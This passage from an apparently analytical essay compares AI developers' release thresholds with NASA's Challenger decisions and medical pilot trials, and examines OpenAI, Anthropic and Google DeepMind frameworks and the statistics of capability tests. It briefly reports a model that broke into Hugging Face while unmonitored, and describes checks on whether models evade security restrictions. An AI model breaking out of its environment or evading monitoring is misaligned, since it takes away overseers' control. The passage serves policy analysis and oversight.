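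A fuller analysis could have helped them. Managers compared only the flights that had damaged O-rings, and among those flights the damage had no clear link with temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

Challenger launched at an air temperature of 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, so the launch met the written minimum of 31°F. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. NASA had set a numerical limit in advance and kept to it, but the limit was too low, and the officials who could have stopped the launch never heard the engineers' recommended minimum of 53°F.

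### How exceptions became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. She told Columbia Magazine that she found instead that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it. She called what went wrong the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually come to treat departures from a standard as ordinary.

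In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes a process that starts with an unexpected result, such as an eroded O-ring. Engineers analyse it, identify a cause, and either make a small fix or conclude that the damage is tolerable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement. When damage appears again, it no longer surprises them because it falls within what they have already accepted. Each decision looks reasonable to them because they compare the new damage with the last exception rather than with the original design.

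Small steps of this kind can add up quickly. If reviewers accept 10% more damage at each review than at the one before, the limit almost doubles after seven reviews, although nobody has approved a large increase.

Pressure to keep to the launch schedule made this worse. NASA did stop flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. It was less willing to stop them for a long investigation of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Early signs of dangerous AI abilities may be more like the eroded O-rings than the cracked duct, because testers can disagree about what a result means and most users of a released model will cause no harm.

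Vaughan also disagrees with the Rogers Commission about why senior officials failed to intervene. The commission emphasised managers who kept problems to themselves. Vaughan argues that people throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but that senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to judge how serious it was. Both accounts can be partly right. Headquarters received a detailed briefing on the erosion in August 1985, which concluded that it was safe to keep flying, but its officials did not hear about the constraint or the waivers. Reporting every waiver to senior officials would have helped, though they might still have approved the flights if they relied on the same analysis.

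The pattern recurred with the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart during re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing, and NASA had come to accept foam damage over many flights. After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers Commission had called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at its centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw.

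### How often criteria stop a project

Accident investigators study launches that went wrong, so their reports can't show how often launch criteria prevented a disaster. Medical pilot trials provide a rough count of how often teams stop a project when it misses its targets. Before an expensive trial, researchers often run a small pilot to find out whether they can recruit and keep enough patients. Many set progression criteria, which are the results the pilot should achieve before the main trial goes ahead. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* describes the basic version, in which researchers compare a figure from the pilot with a threshold and go ahead only if the figure is above it.

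Researchers often go ahead with a main trial even when the pilot misses its progression criteria. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 publications that included such criteria, of which 37 reported completed pilots. Only 17 of the 37 pilots strictly met all their criteria, but 30 of the research teams intended to proceed, so at least 13 planned a main trial after missing a criterion. Only 12 of the 160 publications identified who had set the criteria, and only 44 gave reasons for any of them.

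*Determining external randomised pilot trial feasibility in preparation for a definitive trial* (Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell, 2023) was a follow-up survey of researchers who had run pilot trials. Replies came from 55 researchers who had completed a pilot and published criteria for it. Of these, 26 had met all their criteria, 26 had met some and 1 had met none. Yet 48 of the 55 (87%) considered a main trial feasible, often with changes to the design, and only 4 concluded that it wasn't. Among 34 researchers who had published no such criteria, 32 (94%) considered a main trial feasible. Setting criteria may therefore have made little difference to their conclusions, though the groups are small and only 36% of the researchers contacted replied.

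Of the 55 researchers, 36 said that the criteria had been very helpful in judging feasibility. But missing a target isn't always a good reason to stop, since a team that recruits too slowly can add hospitals. Some teams plan for this with a traffic-light system, in which a middle range of results means proceeding with changes. AI frameworks have a similar middle option when they allow a developer to release a dangerous model with stronger safeguards. This option works as a limit only if the developer has specified which changes are enough.

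Lack of funding stopped some main trials that the criteria hadn't stopped. Researchers named funding and the lead investigator's changing priorities among the most common barriers to a main trial. Of the 19 researchers with published criteria who had applied for funding, 12 had received it, 4 had been unsuccessful and 3 were waiting for an answer. Funders had turned down a quarter of the applications they had decided, while only 7% of the researchers had called their own main trial unfeasible. This gap doesn't prove that funders judged the pilots more strictly, because they have limited budgets and may reject good projects. But unlike the researchers, they could say no without giving up a project of their own.

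### How these practices compare with an AI release gate

These practices differ in who can stop a project and in what the people being tested lose if the results are bad.

| Practice | Who holds the plan? | Who sees deviations? | Who can refuse? | Cost of a bad result to those tested | Cost to others of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | A public registry | Anyone who compares the paper with the registry | Journal editors, who often don't | A less impressive paper | Doctors may choose worse treatments |
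| Registered report | The journal | The reviewers | The journal, if the researchers depart from the plan | Little, because the journal has agreed to publish | Other researchers may build on an error |
| Shuttle launch | NASA and its contractors | Project managers, and senior officials if someone tells them | Managers at each level of review | A delayed launch | The crew may die |
| Pilot trial | The researchers, sometimes with their funder | Readers, if the team published its criteria | The team, or the funder of the main trial | A redesigned or abandoned trial | Patients and funders may waste time and money |
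| AI release gate under a voluntary framework | The developer | Its staff, and outsiders if it reports them | The developer's leadership | Lost revenue or expensive safeguards | Many people may be harmed |

A registered trial leads to a publication, whereas an AI release gate leads to a commercial decision. Researchers can still publish if the treatment fails, but a developer can lose revenue at once if its model gets a bad result. Readers who notice that a trial report switched outcomes can try to correct the record later. After an AI launch, a correction may come too late to prevent harm, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back.

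In medicine, a journal decides whether to publish a drug trial, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug. Registering trials in advance can give the regulator more reliable evidence, but the regulator still has to be willing to refuse approval. An AI developer following a voluntary framework decides both whether to publish its test results and whether to release the model, so even if it registered its tests publicly, it could still release a model that had failed them.

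## What do AI developers' release criteria say?

When a developer both writes the plan and makes the release decision, outsiders have little to hold it to except the wording of its framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is useful to follow closely because it covers most of what should happen between a test and a launch. Version 2 dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, when the company rated a model Critical for the first time, its *Path to Astra* still relied on the existing thresholds.

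### From test to launch at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and it wants to sell access. Under version 2, this is what should happen:

1. Testers run automated tests, each with an indicative threshold that OpenAI fixed beforehand. They use the model's most capable settings and the best tools available.
2. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.
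3. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study by outside evaluators.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.
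5. The group recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes other terms.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. The board can reverse it.

The same process covers some systems that OpenAI never sells, including an agent for staff that is much more capable than earlier ones. It also covers big changes to a model already on the market, such as letting customers retrain it. The advisory group decides whether the process applies in doubtful cases.

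When the group reads the Capabilities Report, it uses judgment rather than simply applying the fixed score. Suppose the indicative threshold on a hacking test is 50%. (The figure is invented, since the framework contains none.) If the model scores 58%, the group can declare that the model has reached the capability threshold, or it can order a deep dive and conclude that it hasn't. If the model scores 42%, the group "may conclude" that it lacks the ability, but doesn't have to. The group uses the score to decide when to look harder, but the finding rests on the "holistic judgment" that OpenAI reserves for itself, so an outsider who knew the threshold and the score still couldn't work out what the group would decide.

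That judgment can also make the gate stricter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document that covers its legal duties, reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is cautious, but OpenAI gives it as an example of its past practice, which is weaker than a promise to always do so.

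For safeguards, OpenAI similarly commits to choosing a way to measure each one and a level it must reach, but its published examples are illustrative and include no required success rates. Overall, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a monitoring system catches 95% of serious attempts at misuse, then on average one attempt a year gets through if there are 20, and 50 get through if there are 1,000. Whether 95% is enough therefore depends on how many attempts OpenAI expects and how much harm each could do. The Safeguards Report must assess the remaining risk, but the framework sets no numerical maximum for it.

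OpenAI's leadership has a great deal of control over its advisory group. It appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding it. The group must try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk.

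The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board can also reverse a launch, which is the strongest check in the framework. But directors can use this power in time only if somebody tells them about the problem. At NASA, officials at the top two levels of review never heard about the O-ring waivers.

### High and Critical

OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter to attackers.

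A model is Critical if, without human help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

These descriptions are fairly concrete, but two competent testers could still disagree about a borderline model. They might differ on how many systems count as "many", or on whether a company network with up-to-date software and a small security team is "reasonably hardened" or an easy target.

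OpenAI's requirements depend on the model's rating. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers it to customers. It also needs safeguards against harmful behavior by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

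This is one of the firmest commitments in the framework, but read literally, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has written down what adequate protection would look like. A separate rule requires sufficient safeguards during development, and the same advisory group and leadership judge whether this requirement is met. When OpenAI published version 2, it had no standard for the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

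The framework's clearest number is in its self-improvement thresholds. One sign of a Critical model is that it lets OpenAI make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time it appeared, the company would have been building much stronger models every month for some time. The leading indicator, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, is harder to measure.

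For its biological threshold, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, if testers compared each model with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model seeming to add much. NASA's engineers made a similar comparison when they judged each damaged O-ring against the last one.

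### When a rival is less careful

The 2021 baseline applies to the question of what a model can do. For the question of how much protection it needs, OpenAI lets the baseline move. Its framework has a marginal-risk clause, a term that lets a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with less protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements on three conditions:

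- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards also block legitimate users, such as security staff testing their own networks. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, the restrictions may greatly hinder those users while protecting hardly anyone.

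Whether that holds depends on how attackers behave. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 60%. OpenAI considers lowering its own figure to 70%. If every attacker simply uses the rival's model, OpenAI's change makes no difference, and 40% of them succeed either way. But an attacker can try both. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting through at least one of them is

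1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 43% before OpenAI's change, and

1 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 58% after it.

OpenAI satisfies the condition about overall risk under the first assumption but clearly fails it under the second. OpenAI makes this assessment itself, so the strength of the condition depends on what OpenAI assumes about attackers.

OpenAI wrote the requirement to stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom". If every developer followed it, none could use the clause to become less protective than the least careful developer. That is better than having no minimum, but the least careful developer would set the minimum. The others could all end up just above that developer's level, and if it then cut its safeguards further, they could follow it down.

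Competitors can also affect an ordinary launch decision, because OpenAI's advisory group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not repeat the three conditions there, so a reader of the published decision might struggle to tell how much a rival's behaviour had influenced it.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

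OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The company described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers a wider range of harm, and counts a risk as serious if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold is far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm.

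The lower bar for harm has mostly not led to lower capability thresholds in cybersecurity. The second of the three tiers closely follows the old High wording, and the third repeats the Critical wording almost exactly. OpenAI says the tier system "seeks to quantify" a model's abilities, but the tier descriptions contain no numbers. The document does state plainly that OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, unless further measures reduce it enough. It also adds tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory.

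In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the checks to earlier in a model's life. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the paper offered some initial guidelines, with a framework to come later.

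On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

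The biggest change from version 2 is a set of checks before OpenAI lets its own staff use a model for everyday work. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment without internet access. In everyday use, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Testers now check beforehand whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether people can monitor its behaviour. They also replay records of past coding work to see how the model acts. Version 2 called for safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity, but the staged review also covers models that nobody has yet rated High.

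Version 2 brings a model under review during development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk by then, so a model whose risk is underestimated can go without that review. OpenAI was not running its newest monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

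The November statement gives one precise figure, saying that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is a useful safeguard standard, but it doesn't specify when someone should give the order. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees the process. The new reviews therefore come earlier and apply more widely than the old ones, but they still depend on the same people's judgment.

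### The same model at three companies

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has centred on roadmaps of safety goals and on risk reports that estimate the combined danger from all the company's deployed models. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons and changed how Anthropic updates its reports on individual models.

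The February rewrite dropped Anthropic's general commitment to pause but kept a narrow one, to delay development if the company believes both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. Any company has that freedom without a framework, so the clarification adds nothing an outsider could enforce.

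Later that month, Anthropic added to outside oversight with version 3.2, which allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's board, to request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. Under its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a launch warrants it and testers are available.

The two companies also measure AI's effect on research differently. Anthropic's threshold is for AI to compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 made clear that this means doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from more computing power, an AI that made researchers twice as productive would speed up progress by only 50%, which is below the threshold. OpenAI's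 Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024. Anthropic's threshold would therefore probably be reached much earlier, but reaching OpenAI's triggers a halt.

Cybersecurity shows the widest gap. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the wording of three companies side by side:

| Framework | What counts as reaching the cyber threshold? | Compared with what? | What follows? |
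|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | The model removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | Not stated | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or invent and run new kinds of attack | Not stated | A halt to development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
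| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | A review of safeguards before external release |
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | No cyber threshold | – | Nothing that the policy ties to a cyber test result |

None of these thresholds includes a test score. Suppose all three companies developed the same model, one that could carry out entire attacks on company networks. OpenAI would have to rate it High and show that its safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind would first have to estimate how much harm it would add. Anthropic could find this ability in its tests without its policy requiring any specific safeguards, though it could still choose to add some.

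Anterola and colleagues base their reading of Anthropic on version 3.0. An earlier version described dangerous cyber abilities but put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic's log supports their conclusion for later versions too, since no entry up to version 3.3 records a new cyber threshold. The missing threshold is a gap in what Anthropic has promised, but we can't infer from it whether the company protects its models less well than OpenAI does.

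OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes what would happen as a result. A model could meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's if few attackers would use it or if it mostly helped with attacks that do little damage.

### Putting thresholds into a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing such thresholds by the expected harm they would allow. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

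expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. As an invented example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The yearly harm is $1 billion. If a new model raises attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $1.8 billion, so the model adds $800 million.

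The calculation then multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service has a factor of 1. Access for vetted customers only might have a factor of 0.1, which reduces the added harm to $80 million. Published weights might have a factor of 3, because anyone could copy the model and remove its protections, and this would raise the added harm to $2.4 billion. A threshold based on harm could allow the first two releases and block the third, while one based only on ability would treat all three alike. The harm-based threshold seems closer to the purpose of a deployment gate.

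A small improvement in a model can greatly increase expected harm. Many attacks are a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. One of the test environments that Anterola and colleagues draw on simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish the whole attack about 19% of the time, while a model with a 99% chance would finish it about 72% of the time. A developer that waits for a high score on complete attacks before preparing safeguards may therefore have little warning.

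The inputs are poor. One recent estimate puts yearly global losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. If regulators set a limit at 1% of existing harm, it would be $5 billion using the global estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure, a thirtyfold difference. The evidence is weakest on how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

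Google DeepMind's threshold, which is based on harm, is a better test than OpenAI's, which is based on ability, but it is harder to apply. A developer that has to estimate harm can choose among many defensible assumptions, so it has even more room to reach the answer it wants. A threshold based on ability is cruder and probably easier for an outsider to check. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which would limit this freedom. They acknowledge that nobody could enforce it without the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

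### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues judged the frameworks of a much larger group of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted these criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement.

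Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also worked out a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied every one of these best practices would score 54%:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
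| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is more informative than the low scores because, while a developer can object that aviation is a poor model for a technology this new, it's harder to argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median company scored zero on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk.

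The best scores are lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

METR counted nine policies with conditions for stopping a deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues examined how firmly companies had committed themselves and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing. It was also often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. These findings are compatible because a company can describe when a halt would make sense without promising to halt.

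Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, as OpenAI does in its marginal-risk clause. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful for companies' internal work than for outsiders trying to hold the companies to account.

The scores warrant some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had also led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark, so the study measures how closely companies follow one group's view of good risk management. The scoring involved subjective judgment and rewarded companies more for having a commitment than for its quality. The results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic earned its 34% before its February 2026 rewrite, while its policy still included the general promise to pause.

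Scoring a company's policy document can't reveal how the company behaves. A company can ignore a precise policy or test its models carefully under a vague one. According to Constantin, OpenAI began in August 2026 to require monitoring that uses roughly 20% extra computing power during its most advanced reinforcement learning. Someone scoring OpenAI's framework that month would have read version 2, which does not require this monitoring.

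## Can a test show that a threshold has been crossed?

Even a company that follows its framework exactly has to decide what a test score implies about a threshold written in words. The threshold describes a danger, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Testers measure something safer and then infer from the score whether the model poses that danger.

A test score can be hard to translate into a level of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model answered 48% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, while human experts averaged 22%. This doesn't mean the model would help a novice in a laboratory twice as much as an expert would. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and do the laboratory work by hand. For another test, of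 unusual biological knowledge, Anthropic conceded that it was unclear where to set a passing score, because it could not tell how much danger a given score implied.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic designed most of its tests to rule an ability out. It concludes that a model lacks the ability if the model scores below a cutoff, but a higher score means only that the test hasn't ruled the ability out. To show that a model has the ability, Anthropic uses harder tests with higher cutoffs. One set of virology tasks has both kinds of cutoff. A score under 50% rules the ability out, a score over 80% suggests that the model has it, and anything in between calls for more testing.

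How a developer treats an inconclusive result depends on who bears the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Anthropic called this a precautionary decision. OpenAI has also sometimes added protections when in doubt. Anthropic handled doubt differently in its decisions on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where the threshold concerned automating its own research.

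### Ten attempts at one attack

A test that closely resembles the danger can still leave a lot of doubt if testers run it only a few times. The simulated 32-step attack on a company network is among the best public stand-ins for a real intrusion. Anterola and colleagues report that, in ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it six times.

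To see how much ten attempts can establish, we can ask which true success rates could plausibly have produced each result. A model that succeeds 56% of the time in the long run would manage two or fewer successes in ten only about 2.5% of the time. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would manage two or more about equally rarely. The rates between these two form the 95% exact interval:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
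|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | about 3% to 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap between 26% and 56%. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in six, though the overlap alone doesn't show that they are equally good.

Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a 40% success rate. If the developer must rule out a rate that high, GPT-5.5 fails despite scoring 20%, because its true rate could be as high as 56%. If a model fails only when the test shows that it is above the threshold, Mythos Preview passes despite scoring 60%, because its true rate could be as low as 26%. With 100 attempts and the same success rates, the intervals would shrink to about 13–29% and 50–70%, and each model would get the same result under either rule.

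The lower the success-rate threshold, the more attempts testers need to show that a model falls below it. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures can't quite rule out a 25% success rate with 95% confidence. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its attempts, as having a success rate below 5%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 59 failures in a row.

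Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the exact confidence interval is above zero. They want to keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt, but a single success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so in practice any success triggers the rule. This is defensible, since a model that can't complete the attack will never trigger it. The rule's weakness is that a model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts, and so avoid the stronger safeguards, 60% of the time.

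They also want developers to fix the number of attempts and the test setup in advance. This matters because performance on this attack rose by as much as 59% when testers let models process 100 million tokens (short chunks of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. The choice of measure also matters. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so a threshold based on average progress would have treated them alike.

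### Showing that a failure is rare

Safeguard standards usually require something to be rare, which takes even more testing. Suppose a standard requires that a model's protections fail in fewer than 1% of attempts at misuse. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts would be 0.99^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, this chance has to fall below 5%:

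0.99^n < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developer therefore needs 299 attempts without a failure. If there is one failure, the developer needs 473 attempts in total. Fifty attempts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

Good protections can easily miss this standard too. If their true failure rate is 0.5%, half the allowed rate, they have only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure. A developer that wants to pass reliably has to build protections that fail much less often than the limit allows, or run thousands of attempts under a rule that allows a few failures.

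A 1% threshold therefore makes sense when each attempt is an automated conversation that takes a minute, but not when each is a two-week attack by a skilled team. For those attacks, a framework would have to set a looser threshold or rely on other evidence. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble what real attackers do. An attacker who finds one phrasing that works will keep using it, so 299 failed prompts written by the developer's staff may reveal little about what a determined outsider can do.

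### The zone of ambiguity in biology

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing quick tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to help determine the risk, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

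Anthropic didn't name the trial. The largest published trial fits the description and appeared six days earlier, but its paper lists the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings AI developers together, and Sentinel Bio as funders. In that paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. They used a harmless stand-in and recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates.

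The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without protocols or instruction. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The primary outcome, registered beforehand, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

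Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to show that the models of mid-2025 were no help, because the tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a novice's odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

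Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the other group did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

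Registration fixed the trial's main result in advance. Without it, the researchers could have led with the finding that, among participants who attended nearly every session, the advantage in growing cells was statistically significant (80% against 63%). After the trial ended, they did lower the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because of a limit in the materials they had supplied, but they did so before learning who had been in which group.

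*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result from a test on computers, in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Participants in the laboratory trial struggled to get accurate answers on DNA assembly, where the models often produced wrong sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Written tests may therefore exaggerate how much a model helps beginners with practical work. The laboratory result may also underestimate what beginners could do with more practice using AI, since participants had only four hours of training and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

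The trial also became outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and by the time the results came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A developer that waited for a trial like this before every launch would be deciding whether to release a model it had already replaced.

A faster trial can produce a clear number and still leave doubt. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked scientists with doctorates to write a complete plan for reconstructing a difficult virus, and registered in advance that a score more than twice that of the group without AI would be an important signal. The scientists with AI scored 1.97 times as high. Their average score was 0.668, and about 0.68 would have been twice the other group's. Chance or one marker's judgement could easily account for a difference that small. Anthropic treated the result as falling short of the signal, but admitted that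 ruling out the threshold for helping state weapons programmes was "less clear" than it would like.

### Asking the staff

By late 2025, Anthropic was relying on its employees' opinions to decide whether its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. A score below 0.6 on the company's set of research tasks would have ruled this out, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

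Anthropic didn't treat this as a crossing. It argued that the tasks were short and well defined, while a junior researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks and work with colleagues, and it turned to a staff survey for evidence on the rest of the job. In February 2026 it did the same for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic wrote that its determination now rested "primarily" on the survey:

| | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
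|---|---|---|
| Research tasks (ruled out below 0.6) | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users | 16, including less intensive users |
| Line set for the survey | Under half think it can replace a junior researcher, and median productivity less than triples | None |
| Answers on replacing a researcher | None thought the model had reached the threshold | 11 thought it unlikely within three months, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
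| Median productivity gain | 100% | 100% |

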